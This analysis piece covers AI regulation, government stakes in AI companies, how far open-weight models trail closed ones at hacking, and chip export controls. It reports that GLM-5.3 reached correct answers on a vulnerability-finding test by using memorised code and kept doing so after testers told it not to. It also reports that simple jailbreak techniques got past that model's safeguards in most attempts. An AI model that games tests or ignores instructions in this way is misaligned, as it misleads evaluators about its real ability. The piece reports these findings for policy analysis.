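The European Union already has a law with the powers that Congress is debating. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, the maximum would be almost $2 billion.

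The strictest duties apply to models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. They have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

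Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission relied on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show companies how they could comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies were still bound by the law, but their refusals suggest that some developers were willing to wait for the Commission to bring a case.

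A contested case could take most of the period to the end of 2028. The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X under another law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023, and fined it €120 million two years later. At that pace, a case opened against an AI developer in January 2027 would end in January 2029. The Commission can demand information or urgent changes much sooner, and a company might comply to avoid a fine.

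The Commission's power to stop a model is also limited to the European market. A developer ordered to withdraw a model could go on training it in Texas and selling it to Americans. It might prefer to change the model everywhere, since running a separate European version costs money, but that would be its own decision. The Commission would also have to accept that European businesses might lose a model they relied on, with no equally good European replacement.

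### Why shares give the government little control

OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, and Sanders has proposed a tax that AI companies would pay in stock. Either could give the public a share of the industry's profits, but whether officials also gained control would depend mostly on the rights attached to the shares.

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, has 11 directors and pays $10 billion a year in dividends. Its managers want to launch a model that officials consider dangerous.

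| What the government owns | What it gets | What it can do about the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent, without votes | $500 million a year | Nothing as a shareholder |
| 5 per cent, with votes | The same income and a small say in electing directors | Very little, because shareholders don't normally vote on products |
| The same shares and one board seat | Early sight of plans that reach the board | Argue against the launch and lose by ten votes to one |
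| One special share with a veto over launches | Almost no income | Block it |

The special share is worth almost nothing as an investment but gives the government by far the most power, though only a veto.

The American government's stake in the chipmaker Intel resembles the weaker arrangements. In August 2025 Washington agreed to put $8.9 billion into the company for about 10 per cent of its shares. It took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 per cent if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. That right gives Intel a financial reason to keep its majority, so a stake can influence a company's strategy without letting officials run it.

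US Steel is closer to the last row of the table. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which lets the president block certain decisions, such as closing some plants or moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI company could let the government block the release of a model, the sale of its weights or a move overseas. But the government had leverage over Nippon Steel because the takeover needed its approval. OpenAI would have little reason to give the government a veto over its launches unless it needed something comparable in return.

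Control of OpenAI does not depend only on the size of a shareholding. After a reorganisation in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held about 26 per cent of the company and had the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held slightly more, about 27 per cent, without that right. A government with 5 per cent and no special rights would be in a much weaker position than either.

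Sanders's tax could give the government more power if it transferred enough voting shares to influence the choice of directors. It would first have to become law over Trump's probable opposition, and the government would then have to build up its holding and use it before the end of 2028. A public wealth fund that held the shares might choose not to use them for control. Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, votes at company meetings but may not own more than 10 per cent of any listed company's voting shares. Jayapal would reserve board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate without the public buying any shares, though the other directors could outvote them.

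A government stake in an AI company might even make officials less willing to restrain it. Suppose delaying a model would cut the value of the government's shares by $5 billion. Officials worried about a catastrophe could still accept that loss, but those who were unsure would have one more reason to allow the launch.

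## How far open models trail the best closed ones

When officials delay a closed model, they keep its abilities from the public only until an open-weight model matches them. By most measurements in 2026, open models took four to seven months to catch up. The FRONTIER Act would give companies longer than that to publish their safety frameworks. But the lag varies with the task and with the criterion for calling two models equal, and outsiders cannot measure closed models that developers have not released.

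### How to calculate the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to count how long before an open-weight model's release a closed model first scored at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this using the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several hard benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model when GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60, which was 9 points higher.

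The gaps in score and time can move separately. If Anthropic had released a model the next day that scored 70, the gap in score would have jumped to 19 points, but GLM-5.2 would still have matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

An open model's usefulness also depends on the job. A company that sorts invoices might need a score of only 45 and so lose nothing by choosing GLM-5.2. A company whose work needs a score of 55 could not use GLM-5.2, however short its lag. If the next open model scored 56, that company could switch to it, even if it still trailed the best closed model in both months and points.

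### What the tests found

In the broadest estimate, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, it measured the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better than that day's best open model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

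That rule is generous, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright. The gap in score averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Estimates of when an open model will equal today's best closed one should therefore start closer to six months than four.

Epoch AI's average also includes the wait for the next open release. If nobody publishes a better open model for a month, the measured lag grows by a month. The simpler method measures the lag only when a model comes out, so it tends to give a lower figure.

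Government testers have concentrated on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level and included finding flaws in software and breaking codes. The testers also ran the models through The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

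The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. CAISI (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later test, from September, in which models had to reason about furniture assembly from photographs. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking.

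| Tester and date | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best available, 2023 to 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
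| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Long simulated attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | The best tested | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

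These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it found for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly over a similar period. Barry's October figure looks worse for open models than AISI's, but he used different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag grew after July.

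An open model can stay the same number of months behind the best closed models while the difference in ability grows. In Epoch AI's May data, GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored about 159. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That is a rise of 15 points in under seven months, whereas the rise from GPT-5's 150 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 159 took more than eight months. When closed models improve twice as fast, an open model that stays four months behind trails by about twice as many points.

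In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 came out only a month after GLM-5.2, so the best open model improved a great deal in that time but still fell well short of the American ones. The test did not give a lag in months. The testers based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run.

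### Whether benchmarks flatter open models

In May, Nathan Lambert argued on Interconnects that open models were further behind than their benchmark scores suggested. He preferred to judge models by what people used for real work. In December 2025, programmers took up Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code tool so quickly that the change was obvious without any benchmark. He expected use to surge once an open model of that quality was available at perhaps $5 a month, and guessed that this might take 12 months or more. He doubted that developers with far fewer resources than Google would soon have a serious competitor to Claude Code, because even Google, with about a quarter of the world's AI compute, had none at the time.

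Small differences in reliability add up in long tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish the job 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it will finish only 36 per cent of the time. A benchmark of single steps would show a gap of 4 points between these models, although one is more than twice as useful as the other. (Real agents can often notice and correct a mistake, which makes the difference smaller.)

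AISI's results fit this argument, since both Chinese models had a longer lag on the simulated attack than on the short tasks. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it used only a few of them. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

Developers can also train their models to do well on well-known tests. Epoch AI reports evidence that open models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and says it therefore probably understates the lag. The security company Irregular examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model used code memorised from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model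 continued to do this even when the testers told it not to. But Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so this inflates the scores of both open and closed models.

There is some evidence that open models became better agents over the summer. Kimi K3 was much more reliable in long hacking tasks than earlier open models, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, although it solved none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest set. Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 realistic multistage attacks, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model.

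*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published in August by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, went further. It described GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as "genuinely capable" of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune. Use of open models has also grown, as Lambert said it would once a good enough agent arrived. Their share of business traffic on the Databricks index quadrupled between July and November. But low prices could explain much of that growth, and nobody has shown that these customers gave open models the work they used to give Claude Code. Lambert's guess of 12 months or more may have been slightly too pessimistic, but the evidence as of December 2026 is inconclusive.

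Measured lags also leave out closed developers' unreleased models, some of which never reach the public. Like training for the test, this makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are. For instance, a lag counted from the launch of GPT-6 Astra leaves out the 27 days or more that OpenAI had the model before launch.

Other biases make open models look worse than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the Chinese models, whereas a determined attacker would. Testing closed models without their safeguards also makes open models look worse by comparison.

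### A test: how long Mythos stayed ahead

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months applied, an open-weight model should have matched it at hacking between 7 August and 7 November. This is a demanding test because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made a large jump in April, and AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat it.

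Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That puts the weights' release at about 28 August, 4.7 months after the Mythos announcement. At the end of September, Anthropic accepted that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 as able to independently build complete exploits (working programs that use a flaw to attack a system).

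*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warnings about Chinese open models, but it also has one in keeping its own products ahead, so it is unlikely to have invented a near tie.

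On that test, the prediction was correct, but other tests give different dates. In June, SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 was already roughly level with Mythos at spotting flaws, about ten weeks after the announcement. But an attacker must also exploit the flaw, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Barry's broader index, with its lag of six to seven months, suggests that GLM-5.3 at its release matched the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up at building one important kind of exploit, but perhaps not at hacking in general.

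In May, Lambert forecast that no open model would match Mythos in 2026. He recalls in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that by October he thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". By his own account the forecast had failed, though Barry's index suggests that he conceded a little too much.

This result means that Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview delayed public access to this ability by about five months. During that time, Anthropic's partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But users are still exposed until they install the fixes. In Epoch AI's October test, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

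For some people the lag was shorter than five months. A criminal whom Anthropic would never have approved could not use Mythos Preview in April or later. If GLM-5.3 was the first model with this ability that he could get, he experienced no lag between closed and open models. He would not have needed much skill to use it either. Anthropic's testers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques that failed against Claude.

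The fact that the prediction came true also doesn't show that the ability caused a disaster. Lambert argued that little had changed a month after Z.ai published the weights, and that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. He became less sure during "Black October", when researchers disclosed a series of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. If the prediction had been wrong, that would have suggested that large jumps take longer to copy than ordinary progress, and governments would have had more reason to think that restricting a closed model was worthwhile. One case can't establish a rule either way.

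By the time GLM-5.3 matched the April model, the best closed models had improved further. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the developer's own figures for ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent. These scores give credit for partial progress, so they are higher than the success rates in Anthropic's test. The gap widened again in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a tougher simulated network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router helped the models.

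The next test is whether an open model can solve Zero Energy. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September 2026. If the lag AISI found still holds, an open-weight model would match Astra's hacking ability between early January and early April 2027. If no open model can solve Zero Energy by summer 2027, the lag has probably grown.

### What it takes to run a large open model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the largest ones don't fit on an ordinary computer. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, and the chips that run it must hold all of this in fast memory. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, needs about 744 gigabytes.

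| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips to hold one trillion parameters | Chips to hold GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 gigabytes | 13 | 10 |
| H200 | 141 gigabytes | 8 | 6 |
| B300 | 288 gigabytes | 4 | 3 |

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word they produce. This saves computation but not memory, because the model may need any of the parameters for the next word. Users can halve the memory needed by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8, usually with some loss of quality.

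A standard server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which is just enough for a trillion-parameter model and leaves 128 gigabytes for conversations. If each conversation takes up 2 gigabytes, the server can handle 64 at once, and 5,000 simultaneous users would need 79 servers, or 632 chips. A skilled operator would manage with fewer by sharing one copy of the weights among more chips, but would still have to answer everyone quickly enough. Developers sometimes recommend well over the minimum number of chips, as Moonshot does in recommending 64 for Kimi K3.

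Hardware limits a ministry or a bank much more than a small criminal group. The ministry needs capacity for thousands of people every working day, and most large data centres belong to a few companies. A criminal group can rent the hardware to run one copy of a model for the few hours or days it needs. By AISI's estimate, one long run through The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Renting risks discovery, because the owner of the machines can watch for suspicious activity and close the group's account. To avoid that, the group has to buy the server.

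Smaller models reduce even this obstacle. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's model, public information about two flaws, one of them in Chrome. They had a working exploit after eight hours of work by the model and 20 minutes of human attention. The model's work cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Kumari. Exploiting published flaws is easier than finding new ones, but it can still work because many victims are slow to install fixes.

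### How distillation and falling prices shorten the lag

To distil a closed model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers, including any solution steps the closed model outputs. This takes less computing power than discovering how to solve the problems from scratch, which makes it attractive to developers with few chips. Developers who rely on distillation also tend to stay behind, because they cannot train on a closed model's answers until that model exists.

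A White House memo of 23 April 2026 argued that models made by unauthorised distillation can look comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer consistently true, and cited the hacking ability of an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.1. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 is weak at building exploits.

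The effect of distillation is hard to measure because developers seldom say where their training data came from. According to Lawfare, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, wrote that Kimi K3's performance could not "be explained away by distillation". His view carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people thought its Chinese competitors merely copied American models. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert likewise thought that distillation helped open models keep up on benchmarks, but not necessarily by much.

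Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai had little chance to copy its answers. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos on ExploitBench within five months. Z.ai could have learned from other closed models on general sale, such as GPT-5.5. If it did, a company that withholds its best model will not delay imitators for long unless its competitors withhold theirs too.

As training methods improve, open developers need less compute to reach a level that closed models have already reached. Lower running costs also let users make up for a weaker model with more attempts. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a user could make 44 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

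Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That is nearly as good as a single attempt with the strongest closed model, which succeeded in seven of ten. Retrying works only where a failed attempt has few consequences for the attacker. A company with a competent security team might notice the first failed attack and block the rest. Retrying also doesn't help with a step that the model cannot do at all.

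## Whether governments can stop open models from spreading

Open models will keep catching up with closed ones only while developers are able to train and allowed to publish them. Governments can interfere in several ways before a developer publishes a model's weights. After that, they can make the model harder to find, host or use in business, but they cannot recall it.

A state can act at seven points, from the sale of chips to the use of the finished model in a company.

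| Point of control | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Limit how large a model a developer can train | Limit how many users a new host can serve; chips already sold keep working |
| Rented compute | Stop a developer from training on machines abroad | Close accounts that run the model, if the owner of the machines notices |
| Access to closed models | Block accounts that collect answers for distillation | Nothing for this model; punishment may deter the next attempt |
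| Decision to publish | Forbid it, if the developer is within the state's reach | Punish the developer |
| Download sites | Tell them not to accept the file | Make large sites delete it; other sites and private copies remain |
| Cloud hosts | Tell them not to offer the model | Ban commercial hosting within the state's territory |
| Business users | Announce a ban in advance | Require disclosure or forbid use; hidden use continues |

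Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the models once they publish them. The R Street Institute is more sceptical, arguing that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, since officials enforce them by tracking goods with serial numbers. That describes chips well but is too strong as a general rule, because a large cloud company would probably obey a ban on hosting a particular model even though the file can't be tracked by serial number.

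### Chips

Chip controls affect open models indirectly, by making it harder for Chinese developers to train them. US policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026 show that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. If each chip were equal to an H100, all the approved chips together would provide about three-fifths of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre.

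Officials would have accepted sales on this scale, but the approvals don't show how many chips reached China. Deliveries that large would have mattered a great deal to developers of open models. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Alibaba alone had approval to buy nearly four times that many.

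Chinese developers have done well with much less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2×10^25 operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). OpenAI used about 10^26 for GPT-6 Astra, five times as many, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, as Woodward and Rogoyski's source estimates, making up that difference would take about 19 months. But open models usually trail by only four to seven months. Either Chinese developers have made up the rest in other ways, such as distillation, or these estimates of their compute are too low. Either way, a chip shortage has delayed them less than one would expect from a fivefold gap in compute.

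Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips will not remain a dependable chokepoint because developers adapt their methods, enforcement has gaps, and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. It recommends combining chip controls with other measures, such as compute thresholds. That seems right, though imperfect controls can still be useful, because a developer that has to smuggle chips pays more for them, gets fewer and cannot easily ask the manufacturer for help.

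### Rented compute and the Megaspeed case

Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but until November 2026 they seemed to be allowed to rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

The Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November is meant to end this. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. According to National Law Review's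 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips installed earlier if their use changes, and suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers.

A developer limited to 750 chips would need about two years to complete a training run of 2×10^25 operations, while one with 20,000 chips would need about a month. These rough estimates assume that each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical maximum at a common level of precision. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent a large training run, but much too high to prevent people from using a trained model, because 750 chips could run 11 copies of Kimi K3 on the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for each. The rule also doesn't restrict a French company that runs a Chinese model for European customers.

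A developer might try to rent 700 chips in each of 30 places. The rule counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads, as they would in a single training run across all 30. Officials would still have to find out about it, which could be difficult if the developer used several foreign companies to hide its involvement.

The department may not have the legal authority for the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had earlier advised companies that providing computing power as a service was not an export. The department had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. It now claims that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. The rule takes effect when the Federal Register publishes it, which had not happened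 when *BIS Buys a New Toaster* appeared in the second half of November.

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, is the best-known case of suspected evasion. On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods. The claim that Megaspeed helped provide restricted chips to China remains an allegation, and an Entity List decision does not require proof in court.

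Lau and colleagues take other parts of the story from The New York Times, which reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. The newspaper also reported that Commerce agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November over his relationship with the former executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied it. These events show that the president was willing to intervene on behalf of the company whose chips his officials are supposed to restrict, though they don't prove that Nvidia helped anyone evade the controls.

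Members of Congress want to add parts of several chip bills to this year's defence bill, and the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. If it passed, a president could not reopen sales on his own, as Trump did in December 2025. The final text was still unsettled in early December. Even a strict law would mostly slow Chinese developers' model releases in 2027 and 2028, and would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

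### Copying and the decision to publish

Closed developers can make distillation harder by limiting how many questions each customer can ask, verifying customers' identities and closing suspicious accounts. Governments can help by sharing intelligence or punishing offenders. Both have to act while the copying is going on, because closing accounts has no effect on a model that has already been trained on the answers and had its weights published.

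Governments can next intervene when a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights. The United States has never required a licence to publish them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights but did not cover open models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Officials never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it.

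According to Lawfare, weights fit export control law better than any other part of an AI system because they are the technology itself. But US export regulations generally don't cover software and technology that is already published. To stop an American developer from publishing a model, officials would therefore have to act before the weights were released and argue that posting them online would send them to foreigners. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that regulators and companies already struggle to say what counts as an export of AI.

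The developer could reply that publication is speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include the usual protections for speech. An American developer might well give in before a court decided, as Anthropic did in June over a closed model. A Chinese developer has no such reason to obey a US order, because its staff, machines and weights are in China.

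Strict American rules on American releases could therefore change where open models come from while leaving their supply largely intact. Just Security argues that shutting down US open-weight development would lead to Chinese models spreading instead, because most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a frontier model and need an existing model to build on. This objection to US restrictions is strong as long as China allows its developers to publish their models.

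### Download sites, cloud hosts and business users

Meta found in 2023 that a developer can do little to stop leaked model weights from spreading. It announced its first Llama model on 24 February and gave the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted them on a file-sharing network where users pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating.

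Today's largest models are harder to share. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 is 2.8 terabytes and would take about 62 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection. That would discourage a casual user more than a company or a criminal group. Removing a model from Hugging Face would therefore reduce its audience, at least in the West. But Chinese users have their own repositories, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, that a US order would not bind.

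Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face could make this point of control more useful to Washington. The Next Web reported the deal in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (September 2026). As an independent company, Hugging Face needed little from the US government. Nvidia needs export licences, faces investigations in Congress and has just relied on the president to get its chief executive back. If officials asked for a Chinese model to be removed, Nvidia would have far more to lose by refusing than Hugging Face would have had on its own.

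Nvidia also has a strong interest in keeping the site open, since free models give people a reason to buy chips. It has better access to the White House than Hugging Face ever had, so it might talk officials out of making the request. The purchase probably makes a quiet removal of one or two models more likely and a general closure less likely. It might also lead some developers, especially those that use a competitor's chips, to publish on other sites too, which would make their models harder to suppress.

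Cloud hosts are a better target for a government that wants to limit ordinary use. Many companies will not buy 64 chips to run Kimi K3 themselves, so they rely on a host. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and Amazon's cloud offers Z.ai's models. Lawfare reports that the American debate has included the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but says the firms that provide access are often best placed to deal with misuse. A host can see unusual traffic and close an account, as the developer of a closed model can, but it has no power over somebody who runs the same model on another host's machines.

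Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the summer that sanctions were "on the table". Sanctions on Moonshot could stop American hosts from paying it or signing contracts with it. It is unclear whether they could also stop Americans from downloading free model weights. The 1977 emergency law exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has decided whether the exemption covers weights.

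Governments can reach business users most easily, because businesses have auditors and lawyers and can lose contracts. Officials have considered making US firms disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to the Reuters report on Cursor's use of Kimi. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that companies exposed to US export controls can already create a legal risk through how they work with a Chinese model. A bank might drop Kimi because of that risk alone. A disclosure rule could therefore considerably reduce Chinese developers' market share without affecting the hackers whom officials worry about most.

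### The dispute over Kimi K3

American officials considered several of these measures in the summer of 2026 and then mostly held back. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to National Law Review, the model was the first from China to take first place on a major coding leaderboard, ranking above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. When the weights came out, it was the largest open-weight model anyone had released, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. The launch gave foreigners an alternative to Fable 5 about a month after the US government had cut off their access to it. It also shook investors' confidence that American companies would stay ahead.

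Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and improperly distilling American models. The government has not said publicly how many Blackwell chips it thinks Moonshot has. Bloomberg's report of the agreement with Alibaba doesn't show whether the chip accusation is true, since a company can rent some chips legally and get others illegally. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials suggested the administration was about to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation.

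The White House preferred to ban particular models on national security grounds rather than ban all Chinese open models, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. A selective ban would harm American businesses less, but officials would have to revise it constantly because users can alter and rename a model within hours of its release. Officials would also have to decide how different a copy must be before the ban no longer applies.

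Technology companies responded with an open letter, published on Nvidia's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* and also by Microsoft (2026). The signatories argue that the world will judge American leadership by whether the country builds a strong open ecosystem rather than by one frontier model. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations supported the letter. Many of them profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft sells access to them. Many signatories would also like OpenAI and Anthropic to have less market power.

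OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. But the Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which force both companies to keep their prices down. If the report is right, OpenAI's two positions are awkward to hold together but not quite contradictory, because a company can oppose broad limits on open weights and still want limits on its Chinese competitors. OpenAI's Dean Ball had publicly called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier development, a claim that Truth on the Market disputes.

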